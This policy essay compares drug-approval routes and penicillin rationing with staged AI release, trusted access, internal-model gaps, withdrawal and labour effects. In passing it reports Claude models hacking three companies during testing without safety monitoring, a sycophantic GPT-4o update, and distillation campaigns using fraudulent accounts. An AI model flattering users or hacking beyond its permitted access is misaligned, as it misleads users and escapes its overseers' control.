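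*Accelerated approval* covers serious diseases without good treatments. It lets a company rely on a surrogate measure, which is quick to observe and stands in for what patients care about. For cancer drugs, tumour shrinkage often stands in for living longer or better. *Expanded access* lets seriously ill patients take an unapproved drug outside a trial, much as the 4,500 AZT patients did. In the European Union, *conditional marketing authorization* serves a similar purpose to accelerated approval, but its legal test explicitly includes the harm caused by delay.

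| Route | What the regulator must conclude | Duties that come with it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency use authorization | The product may work, benefits outweigh risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available | Tell patients what is unknown and that they can refuse; report side effects; keep records | With the emergency, or when the FDA revokes it |
| US accelerated approval | The effect on a surrogate measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit | Run further trials to confirm the benefit | Regular approval or withdrawal |
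| US expanded access | No satisfactory alternative; potential benefit justifies the risk; access won't interfere with trials needed for approval | Obtain consent and ethical review; report serious side effects | Usually approval, or the end of the drug's development |
| EU conditional authorization | Benefits outweigh risks; the need is unmet; full data are likely to follow; having the drug now is worth more than waiting for them | Complete specified studies by set dates | After one year unless renewed, or on conversion to a standard authorization |

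Under the emergency law in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2021), the FDA can limit who distributes an authorized product, who administers it and which patients receive it. The agency must review each authorization periodically. If an unapproved product stays in use for more than a year, officials must explain in writing what is preventing full approval and what they and the company should do about it. If the authorization ends, patients already taking the product can continue if their doctors find it necessary.

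In a *rolling review*, the regulator examines each batch of results as it arrives, instead of waiting for the company to submit everything at once. This saves time without lowering the standard of evidence. The European Medicines Agency began reviewing data on the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine on October 6, 2020, received the formal application on December 1, and recommended conditional authorization on December 21. Most of the agency's work overlapped with the trial, which saved weeks.

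### Cancer drugs and the missing second half

Accelerated approval depends on the company confirming the benefit later. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, checked how often that happened for 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. Each had at least five years of follow-up.

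Twenty of the 46 cancer approvals (43%) were shown to help patients live longer or better, according to OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*. Liu and colleagues found no such improvement in 19 (41%), and results for the other seven were not yet available. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that companies or regulators had withdrawn 22% of the 46, or ten. At least nine uses therefore stayed on the market after failing to show a gain in survival or quality of life.

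Despite these figures, the FDA may have been right to approve the 19 drugs. Regulators who accept weaker evidence should expect some failures, and patients with a fatal cancer may want to take the chance. A drug may also help in ways that survival and quality-of-life scores don't measure. The bigger worry is that 29 of the 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval again relied on surrogate measures, so for those nobody had to show the benefit that the surrogate was supposed to predict.

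The typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study period, though that is still longer than some cancer patients live. Congress has since given the FDA more authority over companies that don't meet their commitments, and Medical Xpress (2024) quotes an agency spokesperson saying that it can now withdraw such approvals more quickly.

### Hydroxychloroquine and a trial that was ready

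On March 19, 2020, President Trump promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a possible cure for COVID-19. Nine days later, the FDA authorized it and the related drug chloroquine for hospitalized patients who could not join a trial. The evidence was thin. FDA (2020) lists laboratory tests on the virus, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and a French report on 20 patients that measured virus levels rather than recovery.

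The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after 79 days. By then a large randomized trial had found no effect on deaths, time in hospital or the need for a ventilator, and doctors had reported serious heart problems. FDA scientists had also used the earlier laboratory studies to calculate that the authorized doses would probably leave too little drug in the lungs to stop the virus. A dose high enough to work would have been too toxic. That calculation needed no new patient data, so someone could probably have made it in March.

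BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* reports that the FDA took more than six weeks to act after first raising safety concerns. But the process eventually worked, mainly because researchers in Britain were running a proper trial, RECOVERY, which tested several treatments at once.

Martin Landray and Peter Horby of Oxford University wrote RECOVERY's plan on March 10, 2020, and enrolled the first patient nine days later, according to HDR UK's *Filling in the gaps*. They could move this fast partly because Oxford had spent years researching how to run large, simple trials, according to the university. The original plan was only 22 pages long, and doctors had to record little more than whether a patient died, went home or needed help breathing. BioPharma Dive reports that the 176 participating hospitals sometimes enrolled as many as 500 patients in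 a day.

On June 16, the day after the FDA revoked its authorization, RECOVERY reported that dexamethasone, a cheap and widely available steroid, reduced deaths among the most severely ill patients by a third. Across all hospital patients in the comparison, it lowered the 28-day death rate by 2.8 percentage points. It may have harmed patients who didn't need oxygen, so giving it to everyone without trial evidence would have been a mistake.

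British guidelines changed the same day; Landray told The Biomedical Scientist's *Which drugs work* that the result "became policy by tea time." Prescribing changed more slowly. Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues found in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19* (2022) that 27.5% of British hospital patients on oxygen were getting steroids in the week before the announcement, and 75–80% in January 2021.

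An earlier report by some of the same researchers was much less encouraging. *Delayed adoption of corticosteroids as standard of care for hypoxic patients* (Närhi, Drake and colleagues, 2020) found that a quarter of eligible patients admitted in August and September had received no steroids. RECOVERY's results implied that steroids saved one life for every 25 patients treated. In the report's data, 1,360 patients had gone without steroids since June 16, so about 55 of them may have died unnecessarily. The 2022 study also found that patients over 80 had about half the odds of receiving steroids that patients under 50 had, though some of the decisions not to treat older patients may have been medically sound.

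Intensive-care units adopted the treatment faster. ACSH's *The Speed of Diffusion* describes a study in which steroid use in these units jumped from 29.5% of patients to 92% once the trial's first paper appeared. Ordinary wards took months, even though this was close to the best case for adopting something new. The drug was cheap, familiar and already in stock, and the instructions fitted in a sentence.

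### Pausing a vaccine for six cases

By April 12, 2021, Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine under an emergency use authorization. Doctors had reported six cases of a rare kind of blood clot in the brain combined with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48.

That is less than one case per million doses, but the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause the next day. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, wrote that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, might be dangerous for these patients. Doctors therefore needed to know about the problem before they saw another case. As in the Cutter incident, officials acted within days on a few reports.

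The pause lasted ten days. By April 23 the agencies had found 15 cases, and they let vaccination resume with a warning. The FDA concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for adults. The pause also did relatively little harm, because Americans could get two other vaccines in the meantime.

Some critics of the pause feared it would put people off vaccines generally. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, looked for this effect in online surveys of unvaccinated Americans. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, however, hesitancy had been falling and began to rise during the pause. Few people who saw the survey took part, so the figures are rough, but they give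 little support to the idea that admitting a fault destroys public trust.

Officials kept monitoring for cases after the vaccine returned. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, among about 18 million recipients. That was roughly 3.3 per million, almost four times the rate estimated from the first six cases. CIDRAP's *FDA limits J&J COVID vaccine as dose shortage looms* reports that the agency then restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take a different one.

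### How much of this would work for AI

The FDA judges a drug's benefits and risks for a stated use. A general-purpose AI model has no stated use, so a regulator would have to weigh its benefits and risks across thousands of uses. A regulator could still authorize a particular product, such as a version that advises emergency doctors. People would also use that product for purposes the regulator hadn't authorized, as happens with drugs. After the FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's emergency authorization for COVID-19, doctors could still prescribe it for COVID-19 because it remained on sale for malaria and lupus. But a general model has far more possible unauthorized uses than a drug does.

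Some benefits of AI are as easy to measure as deaths and hospital discharges, but others are not. A hospital can count missed diagnoses within weeks. A court could count finished cases quickly, but might need years to learn whether the judgments were any good. Developers and regulators would then be tempted to rely on surrogates, such as benchmark scores. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because of thumbs-up ratings, which were also surrogates. The record of cancer drugs suggests that a good surrogate result should lead to a limited release with a deadline for better evidence, which should not be another surrogate.

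A staged release can supply a comparison group if the developer chooses the first users by lot. Suppose a model cuts serious diagnostic errors from 4% of emergency patients to 3%. Researchers would need about 5,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this. At RECOVERY's fastest rate, they could enrol them in about three weeks. (Assigning whole hospitals instead of individual patients would take more people, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results.)

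Randomization works less well when the model affects people who don't use it. If half of a city's law firms get a model and take clients from the other half, comparing the two halves will show a large gain even if the city as a whole gains nothing. Researchers could compare whole cities instead, but there are far fewer cities than firms. There may be no usable comparison for effects on national wages or the balance of power between countries.

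Every dexamethasone tablet of a given strength is meant to be the same, so the results of a trial in June still apply in January. AI developers change their models often, and a customer's instructions and tools also change what a model does. A developer could keep one version available for the length of a trial and run a shorter trial for each major update. The FDA already lets makers of AI-based medical devices ask for advance permission to make a specified range of changes. Trials are harder to use for a model that improves substantially every few months, because hardly anyone would still be using the tested version when a two-year study finished.

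Companies need permission to sell a new drug in the United States or the European Union, so they accept duties in return for early approval. AI developers can generally release a model without permission, so conditional approval for AI would need either a law requiring permission or a large buyer, such as a national health service, that writes the conditions into its contracts.

Several parts of the medical system don't depend on these features. Researchers could write a short trial plan for AI in hospitals or schools before the next big model arrives, agree on a few outcomes, and sign up the sites. The RECOVERY trial would have come months later if Landray and Horby had started from nothing. An independent board could see the results of a staged release before the developer's executives did, and use thresholds set in advance to decide when to widen access and when to stop. Good results could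 then shorten a delay without letting the developer pick the week when the results looked best.

Rolling review would also suit AI. If testers could examine successive versions during training, instead of getting only days with a nearly finished model, they would have their tests working by the time the final version arrived. They would still have to repeat the important tests on that version, because a model's abilities can change late in training.

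Side-effect reporting would only partly work for AI. Officials could spot six clots among 6.8 million doses because the combination of symptoms was so unusual. If doctors slowly lost a skill because they relied on a model, nobody would report it, so someone would have to test for that loss directly.

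## Who should get access first, and can a release be withdrawn?

A developer that releases an AI model in stages has to decide for itself who gets access first and whether it could withdraw the model once people rely on it. With a new drug, by contrast, researchers can pick the first trial patients by lot, and a regulator can take the drug off the market if it harms people.

### Penicillin for civilians, 1943–1945

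In 1943 American companies could make only a little penicillin. Most of it went to the armed forces, because it worked especially well on infected wounds. The War Production Board left the rationing to a National Research Council committee. The committee's chairman, the Boston doctor Chester Keefer, decided which civilians could have some.

Time's *Medicine*, a wartime report on the rush for penicillin, records that only a few applicants got the drug, all with diseases it had already proved effective against. Doctors generally had to try sulfa drugs first. They also had to report how each patient did, so the rationing produced evidence, and by August 1943 the committee had published results for 500 patients.

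That month a New York newspaper helped get penicillin for a dying two-year-old, and other families began to appeal in public. Marie Barker, a 19-year-old from Chicago, wrote to Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's wife. Barker got no penicillin, because doctors believed it could not save someone whose infection had reached the heart.

Barker's need was extreme, but Keefer allocated penicillin by the expected benefit of each dose. To use invented numbers, suppose a heart infection takes ten times as much penicillin as a blood infection, and the drug saves one in ten patients with heart infections but eight in ten with blood infections. The penicillin needed to treat ten heart patients, saving one, could instead treat 100 patients with blood infections and save 80.

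Such a rule depends heavily on early evidence, which may be wrong. Leo Loewe, a Brooklyn doctor who got penicillin directly from Pfizer, soon showed that much larger doses could cure some heart infections. Those infections involved different bacteria from Barker's, so the refusal may still have been right. Keefer could have guarded against this kind of mistake by setting aside a small share of the supply for diseases that seemed hopeless.

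*Penicillin and the American Public* describes how Keefer and A. N. Richards, a senior official in wartime medical research, limited what the public learned. Richards thought it cruel to raise hopes when nearly all the penicillin went to soldiers. Keefer complained that journalists misrepresented the committee's policy and made it harder to allocate the drug well. Both concerns were reasonable, but secrecy probably favoured families with a well-informed doctor or a newspaper's support.

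Penicillin output rose more than 300-fold, from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. From the spring of 1944, a new distribution unit supplied selected hospitals, and their own doctors chose whom to treat instead of Keefer. According to an account from the time, reproduced by Kaiser Permanente (2014), only the three hospitals in its area that treated the most patients could buy any. By December, *Penicillin, indications, contra-indications, mode of administration and dosage for penicillin* (Keefer, 1944) had given doctors four pages of instructions. The government lifted the remaining restrictions in March 1945.

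One expert can judge a few hundred cases, but not a few hundred thousand. American officials were to approve GPT-5.6's first customers one by one, and they would have run into the same limit if the preview had lasted much longer.

### Choosing a rule for AI

Keefer rationed penicillin because there wasn't enough of it. An AI developer can copy a model for almost nothing, though it may lack the computing power to serve everyone at once. It may also restrict access because it fears misuse, wants evidence from a small group first, or wants to give institutions time to prepare. The best rule for deciding who gets access first depends on which of these reasons applies.

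| Who goes first | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Those in greatest need | Computing power is short and some users would gain far more than others | The neediest may benefit least, and applicants exaggerate |
| Defenders | The same ability would help attackers | Defenders may find flaws faster than anyone can repair them |
| Those able to use it safely | A user's mistakes would hurt other people | Institutions with money and staff usually win |
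| Those able to pay | Waiting does little harm, and revenue pays for more capacity | A rich firm's convenience comes before a poor hospital's emergency |
| Winners of a lottery | Applicants have similar claims, or researchers want a comparison group | Chance ignores real differences, and large organizations may enter many times |

Commercial software usually goes to whoever pays for it, and this works well enough for most AI products. Lotteries are less common but can also work. In 1993, the maker of Betaseron, a new drug for multiple sclerosis, could not meet demand and used a lottery to choose which patients would get it.

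A developer can also combine rules. Suppose 200 laboratories apply for 40 places to use the hypothetical drug-design model, and 120 of them can show they would keep its list of poisons secure. The developer could give ten places to laboratories working on neglected diseases and draw lots among the other 110 for the remaining 30, giving each about a 27% chance. The 80 that lose the draw would become a comparison group, and no single drug company would have exclusive access to the model.

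### How trusted access works

In cybersecurity, developers have mostly put defenders first. Anthropic chose the organizations that got Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, takes applications. It started with three levels. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed the most permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still monitored approved users for prohibited activities, such as stealing data or testing systems without permission.

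OpenAI vets institutions for a biology programme it described when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, checking each applicant's purpose, governance, and biosafety and security controls. Approved laboratories can get detailed answers that the ordinary model withholds because they could help either medicine or weapons. The safeguards against making weapons still apply to everyone.

These checks favour applicants with good paperwork, who are not always the safest or the most useful. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them are criminals. If the checks stop 90% of criminals but turn away 20% of honest applicants, they admit one criminal and reject about 2,000 honest people. Many of those 2,000 will have no employer or registered company to vouch for them. A volunteer who maintains open-source software could easily be among them, while the banks that use the software pass.

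Small firms lose out partly because vetting a small firm takes as much staff time as vetting a large one. At ten hours per check, one employee can vet 200 large organizations in a year, but vetting 20,000 small ones would take a hundred employees. Applicants in poorer countries may come from institutions that nobody at the developer knows. They also depend on a foreign government's permission, as Fable 5's users outside the United States discovered in June.

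Penicillin's distributors solved a similar problem by supplying hospitals instead of patients. A software foundation could run a restricted model on volunteers' code, and a national health service could do the same for small clinics. These intermediaries would need good security, because anyone who broke in would get both use of the model and a list of unrepaired flaws.

### When the best models stay inside

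During a long restriction, only the developers and the governments with access can use the most capable systems, and the developers can build the next ones with them. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, warns against delaying public release unless developers also delay development and internal use. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more concentrated.

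Keeping a model internal doesn't remove the danger, either. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares testing a model before release to crash-testing a car, which works because cars are mainly dangerous after they are sold. A model can be dangerous before release, for instance if someone steals it. An internal model may also run with fewer protections. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Anthropic admitted the Claude models that hacked three companies during testing were running without the safety monitoring used on public versions.

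This is a good reason to regulate internal use, but a weaker reason for general release, which would expand the pool of possible attackers from the company's staff to millions of other people. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may already cover models that a company never releases.

### A gap of about nine weeks

METR's November assessment of Anthropic included a chart of internal and public models on AECI, an index of general capability. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used the chart to calculate the daily gap between Anthropic's best internal and best public models from late February to late September 2026. The best internal model was ahead by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 counting the period when Fable 5 was offline.

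dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the trend on the same chart as 29 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point gap is about nine weeks of progress (5 ÷ 29 × 52 ≈ 9). Two internal models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks, ahead of public models with the same dates. dprkay takes each internal model and its public counterpart to be versions of the same underlying model.

The nine-week figure may understate the head start Anthropic's researchers had. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, and a small team could have had it sooner. The index also can't measure the advantage of using a model without the filters that customers face.

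### Release first, or test first

Brinton would close the gap by allowing labs to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. The public would then see every model used to build the next one. Developers would have a strong reason to finish their safeguards, since their researchers couldn't use a model until it was released. Brinton also thinks the rule would do little damage to revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China, but that it would not slow progress enough on its own.

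The same incentive could push a company to release a model before its safeguards were ready. A company could also technically comply by releasing a heavily filtered version while its researchers used an unfiltered one, unless the rule required both versions to be the same. The rule also doesn't give institutions such as courts and clinics time to prepare. They may get less warning than they do now if a beneficial jump has to reach the public before it reaches the developer's own researchers.

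annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed testing period instead. A developer would file a hash of each new version with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so the developer could not quietly substitute a different model later. For a set number of days, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90, staff could use that version only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow earlier use of one named version to deal with a particular incident.

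The developer could keep training during the wait. annawang decided against banning this because a ban would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and because better training methods would accumulate during the pause and could produce a larger jump afterwards.

A fixed testing period protects testers from executives who want to release quickly, and it doesn't require anyone to release a dangerous model. But ten days is short. miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that, under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR spent three weeks actively evaluating GPT-5. The public also learns nothing from a waiting period, and time alone doesn't ensure that the tests are good.

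Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would have a larger effect than the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying. If public release dates stayed the same, a 60-day wait would nearly eliminate a nine-week lead in the models used for research, while a 14-day wait would leave about seven weeks. But companies might also delay their public releases, which would reopen the gap.

A waiting period may have only a modest effect on long-run progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 126 days and a 14-day wait by only 37, because researchers carried on with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. The result depends on one forecasting model,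 but it seems right that a company loses little by using its second-best system for a while if the best is only a few weeks ahead.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, combines the two ideas by proposing that no model help build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. Outsiders would have three months to find problems the developer had missed, which a private test can't offer. But this version has the same weakness as Brinton's. The 90 days start only on release, so a company in a race would want to release as early as it could.

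For a beneficial jump, private testing followed by gradual release is probably safer than either form of compulsory publication. This approach would need an outside auditor who could tell the affected institutions about the new capability before its release. Without one, critics would be right that caution mainly benefits the companies.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Consumers got no transition period (Willison, 2025); the older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5. OpenAI wanted to simplify the choice of models for about 700 million weekly users.

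The reaction surprised the company. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to bring the model back, and by August 12 every paying user had it again by default. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said not keeping it available in the meantime "was a miss", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025).

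OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for subscribers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* gives $20 a month as the price of the cheapest individual plan that included it. OpenAI had in effect rationed the model by ability to pay, and people who relied on it for comfort but couldn't afford a subscription could no longer use it.

Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, just over two weeks later. It said some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and had now had six months. Businesses using the model through OpenAI's API could keep doing so for the time being.

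Two weeks may be enough for someone who uses a chatbot to brainstorm, but a hospital that had to repeat even a three-week trial with the replacement would have missed the deadline.

The backlash should not give users a veto over withdrawing a release. People may become most attached to a system that is bad for them, as the sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o might have been. OpenAI replaced that update with the version users already knew, which seems to have caused much less distress. A company can withdraw a release quickly if it has something familiar to replace it with.

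### Closing an interface and recalling weights

Closing the interface to a model stops new use but doesn't undo what people have already done with it. They will still know about the software flaws it found and the molecules it designed.

Rivals may also have copied its abilities by *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes large covert campaigns that often use networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic warns that companies have released the resulting models without comparable safeguards. Early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by 90 to 99%. A campaign that used to take one month would now take between ten months and more than eight years using the same methods, though its organizers will presumably adapt.

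Once a model's weights have been released openly, the developer can only delete its own copy, end the licence and ask everyone else to delete theirs. Hospitals and large companies would probably obey a recall while criminals would ignore it, so a recall could take the model away mainly from the people who were using it well.

The danger from those copies can also grow with time. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that in a few years people will easily get around today's safeguards, while some abilities, particularly in biology, will remain just as dangerous. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore consider how attackers might use them years later as well as on release day.

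Because published weights can't be withdrawn, a clinic that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that the developer will retire the model, raise the price or obey a foreign government's order to cut it off. For a poorer country, this may matter more than having the newest system. It is a strong argument for publishing weights when the worst plausible misuse is mild, but it fails when a single leaked copy could cause a catastrophe.

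### Making withdrawal workable

A developer can give long notice when it retires a model to save money, but not when it discovers that the model is helping people make weapons. It should therefore set a notice period for ordinary retirements and say in advance what would justify an immediate shutdown. Customers who use the model for critical work need more notice than chatbot subscribers, because they may have to test the replacement and retrain staff.

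A fallback model has to be ready before an emergency, with enough computing power reserved to run it, and customers should have tried it on their own work. An older version of the withdrawn model may share the fault that caused the withdrawal if both versions learned from the same data. A hospital might therefore do better with a model from another company, even a somewhat weaker one.

Contracts can specify who may stop the service, how much notice customers get, who pays for the disruption, and how customers can recover their data and instructions. They can also let a hospital finish treating patients whose care already depends on the system, much as American emergency drug law does. A contract cannot override a government order, so customers still need a way to work without the model.

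Limits on critical use provide that. Suppose a clinic reads 1,000 scans a week with a model's help, but has cut its staff so far that they can read only 400 without it. A 19-day interruption, as long as Fable 5's absence, would leave about 1,600 scans unread. The clinic can read the urgent scans first and catch up on the rest later if no more than 400 a week are urgent, but if 600 are, patients will come to harm. The clinic should keep enough radiologists to read every urgent scan unaided, and have them practise this regularly, because people who always work with the model may lose the skill to work without it.

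## How can workers, public budgets and institutions absorb the change?

A clinic can keep enough radiologists to read its urgent scans without AI only if somebody pays for them even while the model is working. Few institutions have much spare capacity of this kind. The best evidence on what happens when AI output exceeds that capacity comes from software companies, which adopted AI early and keep detailed records of their work.

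### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output by the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

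The company hit its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. By comparing developers before and after they took up AI, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of it. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12%, and most of the remaining gain from their own use came with practice.

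The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

Unreviewed work grew more than that fall suggests. For every 100 pull requests the company once handled, it now handles 310. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310 now. That is a roughly ninefold increase, even though people were reviewing more pull requests than before.

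The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not drop suddenly and the automated checks may be good enough. But this measure would miss slower problems, such as code that nobody on the staff understands. The company was also close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. In its older code, from projects begun before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was about 12% and might have been due to chance. Hospitals and tax offices that run on old software should probably expect a gain closer to that.

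Programmers disagree about whether to keep people in the code review process. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. A software company can often take that risk because it can undo a bad change quickly. Courts can't easily undo a wrongful eviction, so how much change they can absorb will depend on the number of qualified people for much longer.

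### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active user from a year earlier. Developers using all three generations of AI coding tools saved 180% more sets of changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

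Customers may have gained even less. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of them in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people hadn't found them yet.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI output and human effort are strong complements, so that more of one is worth little without more of the other. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If AI output *A* and human effort *H* matter equally (an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple), final output is

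*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, *Y* is 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%, but making *A* infinite raises it by only 26%, because the human stage can't handle any more. Doubling both doubles output. An institution with full queues may therefore gain more from extra reviewers, or from AI that helps the reviewers, than from a better model at the start of the process. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Demirer similarly advises looking for where people spend too much of their time and seeing whether AI can help there.

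These estimates leave out software that companies write for their own use, and bottlenecks in other fields may be looser or tighter. But they suggest that society as a whole will feel a jump less than the people who work at the bottleneck, since customers see 30% more releases while reviewers see closer to the 180%.

### Fewer openings for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

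Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were largely in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them rather than help with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when they exclude technology companies.

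French evidence is similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. *IA générative*, Le Monde Informatique's report on the central bank's research, puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But total employment has not changed significantly more at firms that use AI intensively than at other firms. Fewer contracts are also ending, which helps explain how hiring can fall without staff numbers shrinking.

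Canadian evidence gives more reason to doubt that AI explains the fall in hiring. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. A newer study from the agency found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have been hiring less whether or not the jobs are exposed to AI. If hiring has fallen just as far in jobs that aren't exposed, something else probably caused much of the fall.

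The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others. But it measures the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

In all three countries, the trouble is in hiring rather than layoffs, and the dispute is about how much of it AI explains. Even a modest effect could matter later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge people have written down and worse at the kind they pick up through experience. The senior engineers who now review AI's code started as juniors. A firm that stops hiring juniors may save money for several years and then have nobody to promote.

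### Why a sudden jump could be worse

Employers can absorb a gradual change by not replacing everyone who leaves. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and 100 of them leave each year. If AI cuts the number of employees the firm needs by 8% over a year, it hires 20 people instead of 100. Hiring falls by 80%, but nobody loses a job. The American and French data show roughly this pattern, though less extreme.

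Now suppose the number of workers the firm needs falls by 20%, or 200 people, in six months. Only 50 people leave in that time, so the firm dismisses 150. Many of them would be mid-career workers with mortgages, who have so far been largely unaffected. If other firms in the city use the same model, they will dismiss people too, and everyone dismissed will compete for the same few vacancies.

The change so far has been slow by comparison. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the American gap was growing by roughly half a percentage point a month. Growth was slightly slower according to the revised figures, which are 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026.

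A jump in capability won't necessarily cause a jump in layoffs, because firms still have to learn how to use the new model. At the company with the doubled output, AI users did not gain significantly more than non-users after any of three major model releases, though the comparison is imprecise because few developers were still working without AI by then. But the slow gains of 2025 came partly from people practising with tools that needed a lot of guidance. Firms may have less to learn if a model can do a whole job unaided.

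### What a dismissal costs the government

Layoffs would reduce tax revenue and increase spending on benefits. For example, a worker earns $60,000 a year and pays $15,000 of it in tax. If an employer replaces the worker with AI that costs $10,000 a year, and the government pays the worker $20,000 a year in benefits, the public budget is $35,000 a year worse off. The employer's profit rises by $50,000, and a 21% tax on that profit brings in $10,500. The remaining loss is $24,500 a year, or about $2.5 billion a year for 100,000 workers.

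These invented figures leave out workers who soon find other jobs, and lower prices that leave customers with more to spend. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) calls the net effect on employment uncertain, partly because productivity gains could raise demand for labour. But the benefits of growth may arrive years after the bills, as American states found when they had to pay for sofosbuvir. And if the AI developer is abroad, most of the tax on its profits will go to another government.

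### Income support that starts by itself

In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call to prepare for AI's effects on the economy, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Legislatures could prepare by passing a law now that triggers automatic payments to people if employment falls, so that nobody has to wait for lawmakers to agree during a crisis.

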